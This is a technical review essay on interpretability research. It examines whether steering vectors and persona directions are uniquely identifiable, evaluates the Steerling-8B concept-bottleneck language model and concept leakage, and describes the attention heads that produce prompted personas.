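A rough calculation suggests that most of the reduction in sycophancy does not come from the component along the targeted vector. On Qwen, the devil's advocate vector has a cosine of −0.11 with the targeted vector, which points toward sycophancy. Adding 200 units of the devil's advocate vector therefore pushes 22 units away from sycophancy along that direction, compared with 200 when steering with the targeted vector itself. If the effect is proportional, those 22 units account for about 0.22 of the 2.27 reduction. On Gemma, the components of the skeptic and judge vectors along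 the targeted vector point slightly toward sycophancy. But the effect may not be proportional, and sycophancy may also depend on directions that the targeted vector misses.

Someone who had only the results could say that the model became less sycophantic, more skeptical or more like a judge. Each statement correctly describes a vector that somebody added, but the three are quite different diagnoses of what was wrong with the original model. A search over all these vectors could return any of them, or a mixture.

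### Coefficients that trade places

A list of coefficients can fail to be unique in two ways. Several lists may add up to the same shift in the activation, or several shifts may produce the same behavior. The first possibility is a matter of simple algebra. For a given shift s, the coefficients solve

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ = s

and there is only one solution if none of the directions is a weighted sum of the others. But when two directions nearly coincide, the solution can depend on tiny details of s.

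Take v₁ = (1, 0), labeled "conscientiousness", and v₂ = (0.98, 0.199), labeled "calm". Both have length one, and their cosine similarity is 0.98.

| Shift | Conscientiousness | Calm |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.2) | 1.98 | −1.01 |
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| (1, 0.1) | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| (1, 0.2) | 0.02 | 1.01 |

The last three shifts are within about 11 degrees of each other and might well have indistinguishable effects. Yet a reader going by the coefficients would attribute one to conscientiousness alone, the next to both traits equally, and the last almost entirely to calm. From the first shift, the same reader would conclude that the model needed a double dose of conscientiousness and less calm.

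For two directions of length one with cosine c, a small change in the shift can alter a coefficient by up to 1/√(1 − c²) times the size of that change. This factor is 5 in the example. Real personality vectors seem to overlap much less. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) gives cosines for a set of Big Five directions. The largest is 0.68, between extraversion and openness, while conscientiousness and extraversion are nearly perpendicular, at 0.04. Together, the ten cosines imply that the openness coefficient is the most sensitive, with a factor of only about 1.5. If the five traits in *Steer2Adapt* overlap to a similar degree, this problem is minor for its reasoning recipes. It may be worse for the safety recipes, since several of their prompts overlap in content.

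When there are more directions than dimensions, there is no longer a single solution. If we add a third direction to the example, v₃ = (0, 1), then v₂ equals 0.98v₁ + 0.199v₃, so replacing any amount t of v₂ with 0.98t of v₁ and 0.199t of v₃ leaves the shift unchanged. The shift (1, 0.1) can be written as 0.51v₁ + 0.50v₂, as v₁ + 0.1v₃, or as infinitely many other mixes. Sparse autoencoders are usually in this position because they have far more features than the activation has numbers. Without a further rule, such as using as few features as possible, they don't determine a single mix for a given shift.

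### Vectors that later layers cannot tell apart

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, address the other possibility, that different shifts produce the same behavior. For a small push, the change in the model's output scores is approximately Jv. J is a table that records how much each output score responds to each number in the activation. Suppose there is a vector v₀ to which the output does not respond, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

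J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and v and v + v₀ have the same effect. The same is true of v plus any multiple of v₀, so there are infinitely many equivalent vectors. The set of all such v₀ is called the null space of J.

These vectors can point in very different directions. The "carefulness" vector v from the toy model was (2, −1, −1). If later layers use only the first two numbers of the activation, v₀ can be (0, 0, 6), and v + v₀ is (2, −1, 5). The dot product of v and v + v₀ is 4 + 1 − 5 = 0, so they are perpendicular, yet they steer the model identically. A low cosine between the skeptic vector and the targeted one is therefore poor evidence that they work differently.

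The proof works only if J's null space contains a nonzero vector. J has a row for each of perhaps 50,000 tokens and a column for each of about 4,000 numbers in the activation, and a matrix of that shape need not have such a vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect a large null space because a model's outputs vary in relatively few ways. However, they estimate its size from activations on 200 prompts, not from J. Later layers might respond strongly to a change along a direction in which activations never vary. J also changes with the prompt, so v₀ would have to be in the null space for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath also argue from rewriting the network's weights, but concede that this argument has no practical use for a model whose weights are fixed.

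The argument is stronger when it concerns a limited test instead of the model's entire output. *Steer2Adapt* fits its recipes to 12 examples. To a first approximation, a vector has to satisfy only 12 equations to keep the log-probabilities of the 12 correct answers the same. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so the vector can change in at least 4,084 independent directions without affecting those log-probabilities. Restricting the search to five traits removes most of this freedom. But the search also adds up the results for the 12 examples, and quite different recipes can have the same total.

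### How much the experiments show

To check the theory, Venkatesh and Kurapath made contrastive-prompt vectors for formality, politeness and humor in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each vector v, they drew random vectors v⊥ perpendicular to it and compared steering with v to steering with v + v⊥. A program scored the texts from 0 to 1, mainly by looking for telltale words. With ten random vectors per trait, the average scores differed by 0.07 to 0.12 standard deviations, which is negligible by the usual conventions.

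This would be impressive if v⊥ were large and v had a clear effect, but there are reasons to doubt both. The random vector had length one, and the paper does not give the length of v. If v had length 10, the sum would have a cosine of 0.995 with v, and such a small change of direction would be unlikely to matter. The written procedure also requires the sum to be about as long as v. Since adding a perpendicular vector increases the length, that is possible only if v⊥ is short compared with v.

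The researchers also steered with v⊥ alone, and the texts scored 96% to 101% as high as those steered with v, which they take as support for equivalence. But there is no reason to expect a random direction to make a model polite. It is much more likely that neither vector changed the scores much. The percentages compare raw scores, when they should compare increases over the unsteered model's score. If unsteered text scores 0.90 for formality, v raises it to 0.91 and v⊥ leaves it at 0.90, then v⊥ would appear 99% as effective as v despite having no effect. Something like this may have happened, since the paper describes a difference of 0.022 in formality as less than 2.5%, which implies scores of around 0.9.

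A finer measure gives a different result. On Qwen, the raw output scores under v and v + v⊥ differed about as much as the scores under v and without steering. Either the two vectors are not equivalent, or v had hardly any effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath also predicted that scores under the two vectors would be highly correlated, but with ten random vectors the correlations were between 0.02 and 0.41. Random sampling of the texts could partly explain the low correlations.

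The comparison of two extraction methods, difference in means and principal component analysis (which takes the direction of greatest variation), has the same weakness. The resulting vectors had cosines between −0.54 and +0.32, but their effect sizes differed by less than 0.27. Vectors that point partly in opposite directions would ordinarily push a trait in opposite directions, so similar effects suggest that both were weak. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that directions of greatest variation don't work for steering the Big Five traits, which is another reason to expect little from the second method.

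### Different vectors with a measured effect

Better evidence comes from studies where at least one vector clearly changed the model. In the Gemma results on sycophancy, for example, the role vectors beat random ones. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports another example, using vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning more faithful. In Gemma-3-12B, a vector made from one set of questions also worked on a second set, although it did not align with that set's own vector. In Qwen3.5-9B, vectors from different datasets had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64, but steering with them had no effect.

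Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, found that vectors with different labels produced what looks like the same behavior change. Yap made vectors for autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference, and tested them on an agent that could run code, search the web or ask the user for help. No two vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.086, yet all five made the agent less likely to ask the user anything. Even the deference vector had this effect, which may be because its prompts were partly about following instructions literally, and an agent that does so may proceed without asking. Yap concludes that the vectors mostly act on a single disposition to act independently.

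That conclusion is probably right for three of them. Yap's measure counts a run as autonomous if the agent never asks the user for help, so an agent that stops using its tools also counts. The persistence and risk vectors had the largest effects on this measure, but they mostly suppressed tool use. The other three also increased the number of searches, code runs and similar actions, which is harder to dismiss as an artifact of the measure. However, most of the vectors act at different layers, so their low cosines are hard to interpret. Later layers may turn two quite different vectors into similar ones.

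*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) offers some evidence that different trained vectors can improve a model's reasoning, though not always equally well. When researchers added vectors at different layers of Llama-3.1-8B, most produced a similar shift by the final layer. But when they trained three mutually perpendicular vectors at the same layer, each new one gave lower accuracy than the last. The paper notes that this contradicts an earlier finding that such vectors perform about equally well.

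### Does a component without effect matter?

One reply to the null-space argument is that a component with no effect does no harm. If v and v + v₀ make the model behave identically, a developer can use either. This is a good answer for control, at least as long as v₀ still has no effect on new prompts and after further training.

Two vectors that steer a model identically can give different readings when used as detectors. In the toy model, for an activation of (1, 2, 3), the carefulness vector (2, −1, −1) gives a reading of 2 − 2 − 3 = −3, which indicates a careless model. The vector (2, −1, 5) has the same steering effect but gives 2 − 2 + 15 = 15, which indicates a very careful one. Persona vectors are used for both steering and detection, so successful steering with one doesn't guarantee that its readings are correct.

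Developers could remove the ambiguity by choosing the shortest vector with a given effect, which reduces both toy vectors to (2, −1, 0). They would then have a unique vector to publish, but they would still have to name it. If one of the original vectors came from prompts about carefulness and the other from prompts about formality, the algebra doesn't determine which name to keep.

### Making the directions perpendicular

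Making the directions perpendicular prevents coefficients from trading off against each other, since each then depends only on how far the shift goes along its own direction. But it also changes the directions. The Gram–Schmidt procedure keeps one direction as it is and removes its component from the next. In the earlier example, the trait processed first gets the larger coefficient. Starting with conscientiousness gives the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the shift (1, 0.1) is 1.0 conscientiousness and 0.1 calm. Starting with calm gives (0.98, 0.199) and (0.199, −0.98), and the same shift is 1.0 calm and 0.1 conscientiousness.

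A symmetric method treats both directions alike but rotates each by about 39 degrees (a cosine of 0.77 with the original). Researchers would have to gather any evidence that the labels fit the original directions again for the rotated ones.

Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, applied that method to Big Five vectors in two models and had GPT-4o-mini rate the steered text from 1 to 5 on each trait. On Llama-3-8B, switching from negative to positive steering with the original openness vector raised the openness rating by 3.1 points and lowered the neuroticism rating by 3.5. With exactly perpendicular vectors, openness rose by 2.9 and neuroticism fell by 3.0, so both the intended and the unwanted effects mostly remained. Part of the unwanted effects may reflect how a judge reads personality, since text that sounds open and outgoing also tends to sound untroubled.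 The text was also less fluent than in the group's earlier experiments. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* reports that strict orthogonality substantially reduced steering power.

Developers may not need perpendicular vectors for control. In *PERSONA* (2026), the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" had a similarity of 0.60, but steering with one changed the other trait only 18% as much as the intended trait, which a developer could reasonably accept. Making the vectors perpendicular gives someone interpreting the coefficients a unique set of numbers, but it doesn't make the vectors' names more accurate.

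### Sparsity and more varied data

Venkatesh and Kurapath also list conditions under which a unique answer can be recovered, such as the underlying traits being statistically independent or the true vector having only a few nonzero entries. They acknowledge that these are strong assumptions and leave most of the testing to future work. Independence looks doubtful for personality, since formal text is often polite and the Big Five vectors overlap.

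*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) uses pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts. If each pair differs in only a few, and the combinations vary enough, the method can recover a separate steering vector for each concept, up to order and scale. Without sparsity, the guarantee is weaker, and the learned vectors may be mixtures. For example, a vector labeled "honesty" might be 0.8 honesty + 0.6 calm, and any of the vectors may change every concept.

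"Up to order" means that the method returns a set of unlabeled directions, which somebody still has to name. Sparsity can restore uniqueness, but it helps with naming only by supplying cleaner directions to test. The assumption of sparsity also has to be true of the model. A rule that always selects the shortest list of features will return a short list even if the model's behavior depends on many small changes.

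More varied data can do more to make the names accurate, because it can separate concepts that usually occur together. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) plots its training examples along a warmth vector and a sycophancy vector. Making the vectors perpendicular made the plot clearer, but there were still almost no examples that were warm without being sycophantic. Algebra can't reveal how a model represents a combination that is missing from the data. Someone would have to write texts in which a warm speaker tells the user an unwelcome truth, and others in which a cold speaker flatters the user, and then compute the vectors again.

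### Removing one explanation from another

Researchers can also test rival names directly. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, made risk-taking vectors in nine ways for four models. They measured the models' choices in two gambling tasks and their answers to two questionnaires. Vectors made from instructions such as "Flip as many cards as possible" affected both. They then subtracted any component of these vectors along directions for superficial cues, such as a preference for larger quantities. Only 32% of the effect on choices remained, so such cues explain most of the effect that risk-taking had seemed to explain.

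Other vectors affected either the choices or the questionnaire answers, and the two groups were nearly perpendicular. The vectors in each group kept 92% to 102% of their effect after the researchers removed the other group's directions. The low cosines therefore corresponded to separate causes in this case, but the researchers could not have established that from the cosines alone.

Kocielnik and colleagues removed rival directions in two ways. The first is to edit the vector before adding it. The second is to remove the directions from the model's activations at every layer, which also removes any component that appears only after later layers have processed the vector. To test sycophancy this second way, one would steer toward the skeptic while removing the targeted direction throughout the model. If the skeptic vector stopped working, "less sycophancy" would be a good description of what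 both vectors do. If it kept working, there would be a case for skepticism as a separate explanation. Kelkar and colleagues have tried the first kind of removal, but they leave the results out of their main analysis, partly because those for Gemma come from a single test seed.

When a recipe comes from a search, developers could start with the easier step of publishing the other recipes that scored about as well. Han and colleagues could publish the best of the 400 recipes for a task along with every recipe whose score is too close to the best to tell apart on 12 examples. If conscientiousness has a clearly positive coefficient in all of them, it probably contributes to the coding score. If its coefficient ranges from −1 to 2, the published value mainly reflects where the search happened to stop.

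## A language model built to predict through named concepts

Recipes and steering vectors are open to the objection that another direction would have worked as well, partly because researchers estimate the directions after the model is trained. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) instead built the directions into Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters that learned them during training along with everything else. Its developer, Guide Labs, calls it the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to its input, to concepts people understand and to its training data in the release post *Steerling-8B* (2026).

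### The concept module

Steerling is a diffusion language model, which means that it fills in masked tokens, here in blocks of 64, instead of writing strictly from left to right. Its concept module comes after the last of 32 layers, just before the step that gives every possible token a score. The module splits the final activation h into three parts:

h = k + u + e

The first part, k, is a sum of labeled concept directions, each multiplied by a coefficient between 0 and 1. The second, u, is a similar sum of unlabeled directions, and e is the remainder. The model has 33,732 labeled concepts and 101,196 unlabeled ones, and the finished version uses at most 32 labeled and 128 unlabeled concepts at each token.

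A token's score is the dot product of h with that token's own vector w, so the score splits in the same way:

score = k·w + u·w + e·w

Suppose h is (3, 2), and the direction for "football", (2, 0), has a coefficient of 0.9. One unlabeled direction, (0.5, 1), has a coefficient of 0.8. Then the labeled part k is (1.8, 0), the unlabeled part u is (0.4, 0.8) and the leftover e is (0.8, 1.2). If the vector for the token "goal" is (1, 1), its score is 5. "Football" contributes 1.8, the unlabeled concept 1.2 and the leftover 2. Zhou and colleagues divided up an image classifier's scores similarly, but they learned their concept vectors after the classifier was trained.

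### Learning the labeled and unlabeled concepts

To name the concepts, Madsen and colleagues had a language model tag 44 million short passages. They grouped 14 million distinct tags into clusters, had the language model name each cluster, and merged near-duplicates. A smaller model then labeled the training text's roughly 11 billion passages.

Each label applies to a passage, not to a particular token. The training procedure therefore combines a concept's coefficients at the passage's masked tokens into one probability:

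p = 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)(1 − c₃)…

Coefficients of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.784. Training pushes p toward 1 if the passage has the label and toward 0 if it doesn't. For much of training, the researchers replaced many of the predicted coefficients with the labels so the model would learn to use each direction for the concept it was named after.

The unlabeled concepts learn to reproduce the part of the activation that the correct labels don't account for. A penalty discourages correlation between the labeled and unlabeled parts. The unlabeled concepts can be named only after training, like a sparse autoencoder's features. Guide Labs presents a sample of 50 in *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* and notes that activations can be decomposed in infinitely many ways, with no ground truth for choosing among them. That is a good reason to fix a list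 of concepts before training, but three quarters of Steerling's concepts were not on the list.

### Performance cost

On seven benchmarks, the base model averaged 51.6%. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, had averages ranging from 48.2% to 67.3%, with a mean of 57.8%. The gap was wider after instruction training. Steerling then averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, while five comparable models averaged 45.4%.

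These comparisons don't isolate how much the concept module hurts performance, because the models also differ in data, compute and design. For a more direct comparison, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the module. They found a small change in how loss falls with compute, and no sign that the module raises loss more at larger scales. This is encouraging, but the largest of those runs used about 1/250 of Steerling's compute. The paper reports no 8-billion-parameter model without the module, so any estimate of the module's effect at that size is an extrapolation.

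### Steering along a built-in direction

To steer Steerling, the researchers add a concept's direction to the activations at masked tokens from a chosen layer onward. They tested this on 72 random concepts and scored the results much as AxBench does, but rated only the concept and quality.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, after pretraining | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
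| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

At first, steering damaged the text, and roughly a third of concepts never became active at any strength. The researchers link the second problem to rarer concepts, and they attribute both problems to the fact that training never included added directions. The module's position may also matter. The model uses each concept direction after its last layer, but steering adds it in earlier layers, where the same vector may not have the same meaning.

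The researchers therefore included steering in the next stage of training. They added a concept's direction and rewarded the model for raising the matching coefficient and producing words typical of that concept. Steering improved, but only matched the earlier prompting result. So the model relies on these directions when it scores tokens, but it had to be trained to respond to them in earlier layers.

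Using negative steering to subtract the direction for academic and commercial publishing lowered the scores of publishing words but raised those of unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints". To fix this, the method now combines negative steering with a separate correction that lowers only the scores of tokens the concept favors.

### What building the concepts in achieves

Steerling's "football" direction is one of the model's parameters, rather than an estimate someone made later. Its name existed before training, so nobody chose it to suit the result. Retraining the model would change the directions but not the list of labeled concepts.

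The arithmetic is also much simpler than for steering at a middle layer, because no nonlinear layers come between the concept module and the token scores. Two concepts therefore can't combine to produce an effect that neither has alone. In the example, removing "football" with everything else held fixed lowers the score for "goal" by exactly 1.8. The coefficients in *Steer2Adapt* can't be used to calculate an effect this way. Steerling's coefficients and directions give an exact answer to the narrow question of how each part of the final activation affects a token's score.

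### The leftover term

When one term is defined by subtraction, the sum is exact for any choice of directions, including random ones. If we replace the football direction with (0, 2), the leftover becomes (2.6, −0.6) and the three parts still add up to h. "Football" also keeps its contribution of 1.8, although its new direction is perpendicular to the old one.

Because the module keeps the leftover, its output activation is the same as its input, so it doesn't force information through the concepts. If someone lowers the football coefficient and recomputes the leftover, the leftover grows to compensate and the output doesn't change. The 1.8-point effect appears only if the leftover stays fixed.

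Madsen and colleagues tried removing the leftover from a model with a backbone of about 1.5 billion parameters. On HellaSwag, a four-choice test of everyday reasoning, the model's accuracy was about 0.31 without the leftover and 0.36 with it. Guessing gives 0.25, so removing the leftover eliminated nearly half of the model's advantage over chance. They kept the leftover in Steerling but trained the model to depend on it less, partly by dropping it at random.

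To measure how much goes through the concepts, they use

concept contribution = (|k·w| + |u·w|) / (|k·w| + |u·w| + |e·w|)

This is 60% in the football example. Steerling's average was 87.6% before instruction training and 89.3% after it. These figures combine labeled and unlabeled concepts, so they don't show how much of a prediction comes from the labeled ones. The unlabeled concepts learn to reproduce whatever the labeled concepts miss, so the total could be high even if the labeled concepts contributed very little.

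The absolute values can also hide cancellation. If the three contributions are 10, −9 and 1, the measure is 95%, although the leftover, which contributes the 1, supplies half of the final score of 2. A contribution affects the choice of token only if it differs between tokens. If "football" adds 1.8 to both "goal" and "match", it doesn't help explain why the model wrote "goal" rather than "match".

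Reporting the labeled share separately would be useful. The researchers could also switch off all the labeled concepts, hold the other parts fixed and measure how much performance drops, as Ferrao and colleagues did with groups of features in FSRL.

### Who checked the names

People checked only a small sample of the names. Nine annotators reviewed a total of 100 concepts by looking at words that were unusually common in passages with each label. They judged that the words formed a recognizable concept in 55% of their responses and were incoherent or noisy in 17%. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts from 1 to 5, without knowing where each name came from. The language model's names averaged 3.98, names written by other annotators averaged 3.50, and names borrowed from two kinds of similar concept averaged 2.72 and 2.08.

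The names therefore describe the words fairly well, at least for those 34 concepts, which are about one in a thousand of the total. But the annotators judged words from labeled passages, not the model's directions. A language model checked the directions by rating how well each name matched the tokens whose scores the direction raises most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means that the tokens partly represent the concept and 4 means that they mostly do. This tests which tokens a direction promotes, but not what makes the direction active.

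The concept loss, which measures whether concepts become active on the right passages, was 0.002. A low loss is easy to reach because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any one passage. In a test of the labeling model, passages had about eight labels each. At that rate, a system that ignored the text and gave every concept the same average probability would have a loss of about 0.0023. The reported figure is therefore too coarse to show how well Steerling detects its concepts. Precision and recall on passages labeled by people would be much more informative.

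The training labels often fit the text only loosely. A language model rated the relevance of labels on new passages at 2.94 out of 5 on average, and the researchers counted a rating of 2, meaning a weak or tangential connection, as a success.

### Leakage in image classifiers

Concept bottleneck models for images have a longer record of similar problems. These models first predict concepts, such as the color of a bird's belly, and then predict the class from the concept scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) reported about the same accuracy as ordinary classifiers on two tasks, so the readable middle step seemed to reduce accuracy very little.

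A concept score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for, which researchers call leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a network to score two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". A second network predicted from those two scores whether a digit was odd or even. None of the remaining digits was a 4 or a 5, so the concepts were useless for this task and accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

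The scores were graded probabilities, and some digits look more like a 4 than others. The "4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the main direction along which the images varied, and that direction alone predicted odd or even correctly 86% of the time. The first network had finished training before the second began, so its training did not reward hiding information about odd and even numbers in the scores. Someone who read the second network's weights might still have concluded that resemblance to a 4 makes a number odd or even.

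Mahinpei and colleagues also found that an unlabeled slot added for a missing concept did not reliably capture it and sometimes picked up information about the labeled concepts. Removing correlations between concepts did not stop leakage either, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. Both findings are relevant to Steerling, which has unlabeled concepts and a penalty on correlation. The measured overlap between its labeled and unlabeled parts rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction training.

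Madsen and colleagues substituted the correct labels during training to counter leakage. In one trial, they phased out the substitution during pretraining. The rating for how well directions matched their names stalled near 2.6, compared with about 3.7 when they kept substituting labels half of the time. Evidently, the directions don't stay matched to their names without continued substitution. In the finished model, all the coefficients are graded predictions, so leakage remains possible.

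### Classifying birds with random words

Even meaningless concepts can support accurate predictions if there are enough of them. *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) compared descriptions written by GPT-3 with random combinations of one to five English words as concepts for identifying bird species. With 512 concepts of either kind, classification was as accurate with the random combinations as with the descriptions. With only 64, accuracy with the random combinations dropped sharply.

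Suppose an image's activation is (x, y), the score for "teapot" is x + 2y and the score for "Thursday" is 3x − y. If the scores are 5 and 1, then x must be 1 and y must be 2. A classifier can therefore recover the whole activation from the two scores and use it to identify the bird, even though neither concept is relevant. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if activations vary along only m independent directions, m random concepts can be enough to recover them exactly.

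Steerling has 33,732 labeled concepts for an activation of 4,096 numbers, so a weighted mix of concepts could match the activation even if their names were wrong. The limit of 32 concepts per token and the training labels make this harder, but good benchmark scores still can't show that the names are accurate. A useful control would be to train a small version on passages with randomly reassigned labels. If its benchmark scores and concept contribution were about as high as usual, neither measure would be evidence that the names are accurate.

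### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to turn each concept score into a yes or no. This would have worked in the digit experiment, where every correct answer was no. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can carry a surprising amount of information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tries to keep graded scores without the leak by making repeated yes-or-no predictions with random parts of the network switched off.

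*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) proposes two scores for leakage, the hidden information that predicted concepts carry. One measures how much more a predicted concept reveals about the answer than its true value does, and the other measures how much more predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true values do. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both scores to four designs. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.0523 and 0.0124, while ECBM scored 0.0017 and 0.0000. ECBM's scores were so low because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Steerling's leftover and unlabeled concepts could have a similar effect, since information that reaches the answer through them doesn't have to be hidden in the labeled concepts.

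Limiting the number of concepts makes it harder to reconstruct the activation. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, cap the number that contribute to a decision. They take candidate concepts from a sparse autoencoder, but treat each name as a hypothesis and train a new concept layer on images that a language model has labeled for that concept. On five of six image datasets, *AnyBottle* (2026) needed 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier using the same dictionary. Steerling similarly limits each token to 160 concepts, but this limit doesn't apply to the leftover.

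A small set of concepts may also leave out something the task needs. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points out that a model forced to predict through the concepts alone can then perform substantially worse. This seems to have happened when Madsen and colleagues removed the leftover, so it may be reasonable to allow some unnamed information to keep the model capable, as long as the share of that information is reported.

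The most direct remedy is to compare concept scores with correct labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that random labeling mistakes can cancel out, while consistent ones teach the model the wrong concept. If a labeling system always marks "sky" and "clouds" together, the model can't learn to separate them. Steerling's labels all came from language models, so people would need to check them for consistent mistakes.

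### Why a concept was active

Even with perfect labels and no leftover, the coefficients would describe only the last step of a prediction. A small network computes them from the activation after all 32 layers, when most of the model's computation is already done. If the model completes "17 + 25 =" with "42" and the module gives "arithmetic" a large coefficient, we learn the topic of the text but not how the model added the numbers. Nearly all of Steerling's labeled concepts are topics like this. Only about 80 concern tone, and eight concern alignment.

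According to a forum post about the model, *Steerling-8B*, training coefficients to match labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The concepts do affect the final step in *Steerling-8B*, because their contributions are part of every score. But the earlier layers may determine the answer through computation that no concept describes, and the module would then divide the result among the concepts.

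Steerling provides two other kinds of explanation. One estimates how much each input token affected the output by comparing it with a masked token, a sensible comparison because masked tokens appeared throughout the model's training. The other finds training passages similar to the output, and Madsen and colleagues say it doesn't identify causes. The first could show that "17" and "25" mattered to the answer, but neither shows how the layers combined them. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that either does, and they say their definition of an interpretable model doesn't require people to understand every part of it.

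## From a direction to the parts of the model that use it

Steerling's coefficients describe the last step of a prediction, and a steering recipe describes a vector that someone adds partway through. Neither describes what the rest of the model does. To describe that, researchers have to find the parts that write a direction into the activation and the parts that read it afterwards. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) begins to identify the parts that write persona vectors into the activation.

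### Three attention heads

An attention layer contains many attention heads that work side by side. For each token, a head scores the tokens so far for relevance, takes a weighted average of information from them, and turns the result into a vector. The layer's output is the sum of these vectors:

attention output = head 1 + head 2 + … + head H

Because the output is a plain sum, a researcher can measure or change one head's share separately.

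Izawa and colleagues made vectors for six traits in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humor, passion and being a "loser" (chronically helpless). They computed each vector at the input and output of every attention and MLP layer to see where the trait's direction forms. The direction changed gradually through the early layers, turned sharply after the attention output of layer 20 in Qwen and layer 14 in Llama, and then stayed nearly constant. When they added the vectors to the output of one component at a time, trait scores rose mainly at those same attention layers.

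To find the heads responsible, they scored each one by a dot product:

score of a head = (the head's part of the trait vector) · (the attention layer's whole trait vector)

If the layer's vector is (3, 1) and three heads contribute (2, 1), (1.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), their scores are 7, 5 and −2, so the third head pushes against the trait. Heads 3, 5 and 28 scored highest for all six traits in Qwen's layer 20, as did heads 24, 30 and 32 in Llama's layer 14. Izawa and colleagues call these Style Modulation Heads. Steering any one of them raised trait scores, although the most effective head depended on the trait.

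They also tested removal by prompting Qwen to show a trait and setting the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero. The trait scores fell sharply, while the text stayed coherent and scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed. Zeroing random heads did not have this effect. This supports the claim that a small share of the model's heads produces most of a prompted persona. It doesn't show that three heads produce the trait on their own, because the researchers removed heads from layers 20, 15 and 19 in turn.

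### Steering only the heads

Persona steering usually adds a vector to the full activation, which contains the outputs of all earlier layers. Izawa and colleagues suspected that a vector computed there picks up irrelevant material, and that amplifying it damages the text. To test this, they steered at five sites with a range of strengths. GPT-4.1-mini rated the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The table gives the average trait score each site could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or above.

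| Steering site | More humor, Qwen | More hallucination, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activation after the MLP | 17.8 | 26.4 |
| Activation after attention | 29.6 | 56.3 |
| Whole attention output | 28.9 | 36.3 |
| Style heads only | 60.7 | 38.5 |
| Style heads and heads that push against the trait | 41.1 | 25.9 |

Steering only the style heads did best in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. The three exceptions on Llama all involved increasing evil, sycophancy or hallucination. The advantage can't be due to weaker steering, because the comparison covers many strengths at each site. The researchers had thought that including the opposing heads might protect coherence, but it made the results worse.

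Much of the damage would not have shown up on ordinary benchmarks. When the researchers steered Qwen through the full activation, its MMLU score changed by at most 0.5% for every trait except hallucination, even at strengths where its writing had become incoherent. A recipe that improves one-letter answers, as in *Steer2Adapt*, could therefore harm longer ones.

### Steps still missing

A full account of a prompted persona would trace information from the words of the prompt into the heads, and from the heads' output through later layers to the choice of words. Izawa and colleagues located an important middle step. Their evidence covers what the heads write, but doesn't show which words the heads read or how later layers use the result. The same three heads are also used for evil and humor, so identifying the heads can't explain why one answer is evil and another is funny. That difference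 depends on the vectors the heads write and on what later layers do with them.

The style heads help explain how a prompt produces a persona, but steering bypasses them. It adds a vector to Qwen's activation after layer 20, when the heads have already processed that token. The vector imitates their output without passing through them, so an explanation of the steered persona would have to begin at layer 20 and continue through the later layers.

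The three-head result may also hold only for small models. In Gemma-3-12B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Izawa and colleagues found style heads in several layers, and Gemma's persona vectors changed direction sharply more than once.

### A persona's shift without its text

A prompt and a vector can differ in how long their influence lasts. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, studied prompts such as "As Warren Buffett, give advice", which combine a persona with a task. For each combination, Xu recorded activations under four prompts: a neutral one, one with only the persona, one with only the task, and one with both. The differences from the neutral prompt give a persona shift and a task shift, and the hypothesis is that they add up:

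activation with both ≈ neutral activation + persona shift + task shift

Xu replaced the real activation at the last token of the prompt with this sum, then used KL divergence to compare the model's predictions for the next ten tokens with its normal ones. KL divergence is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. On Gemma-2-2B with short personas, the sum was an excellent substitute in the early layers and a poor one later, with a median divergence of 0.0004 at layer 6, 0.033 at layer 10 and 1.371 at layer 18.

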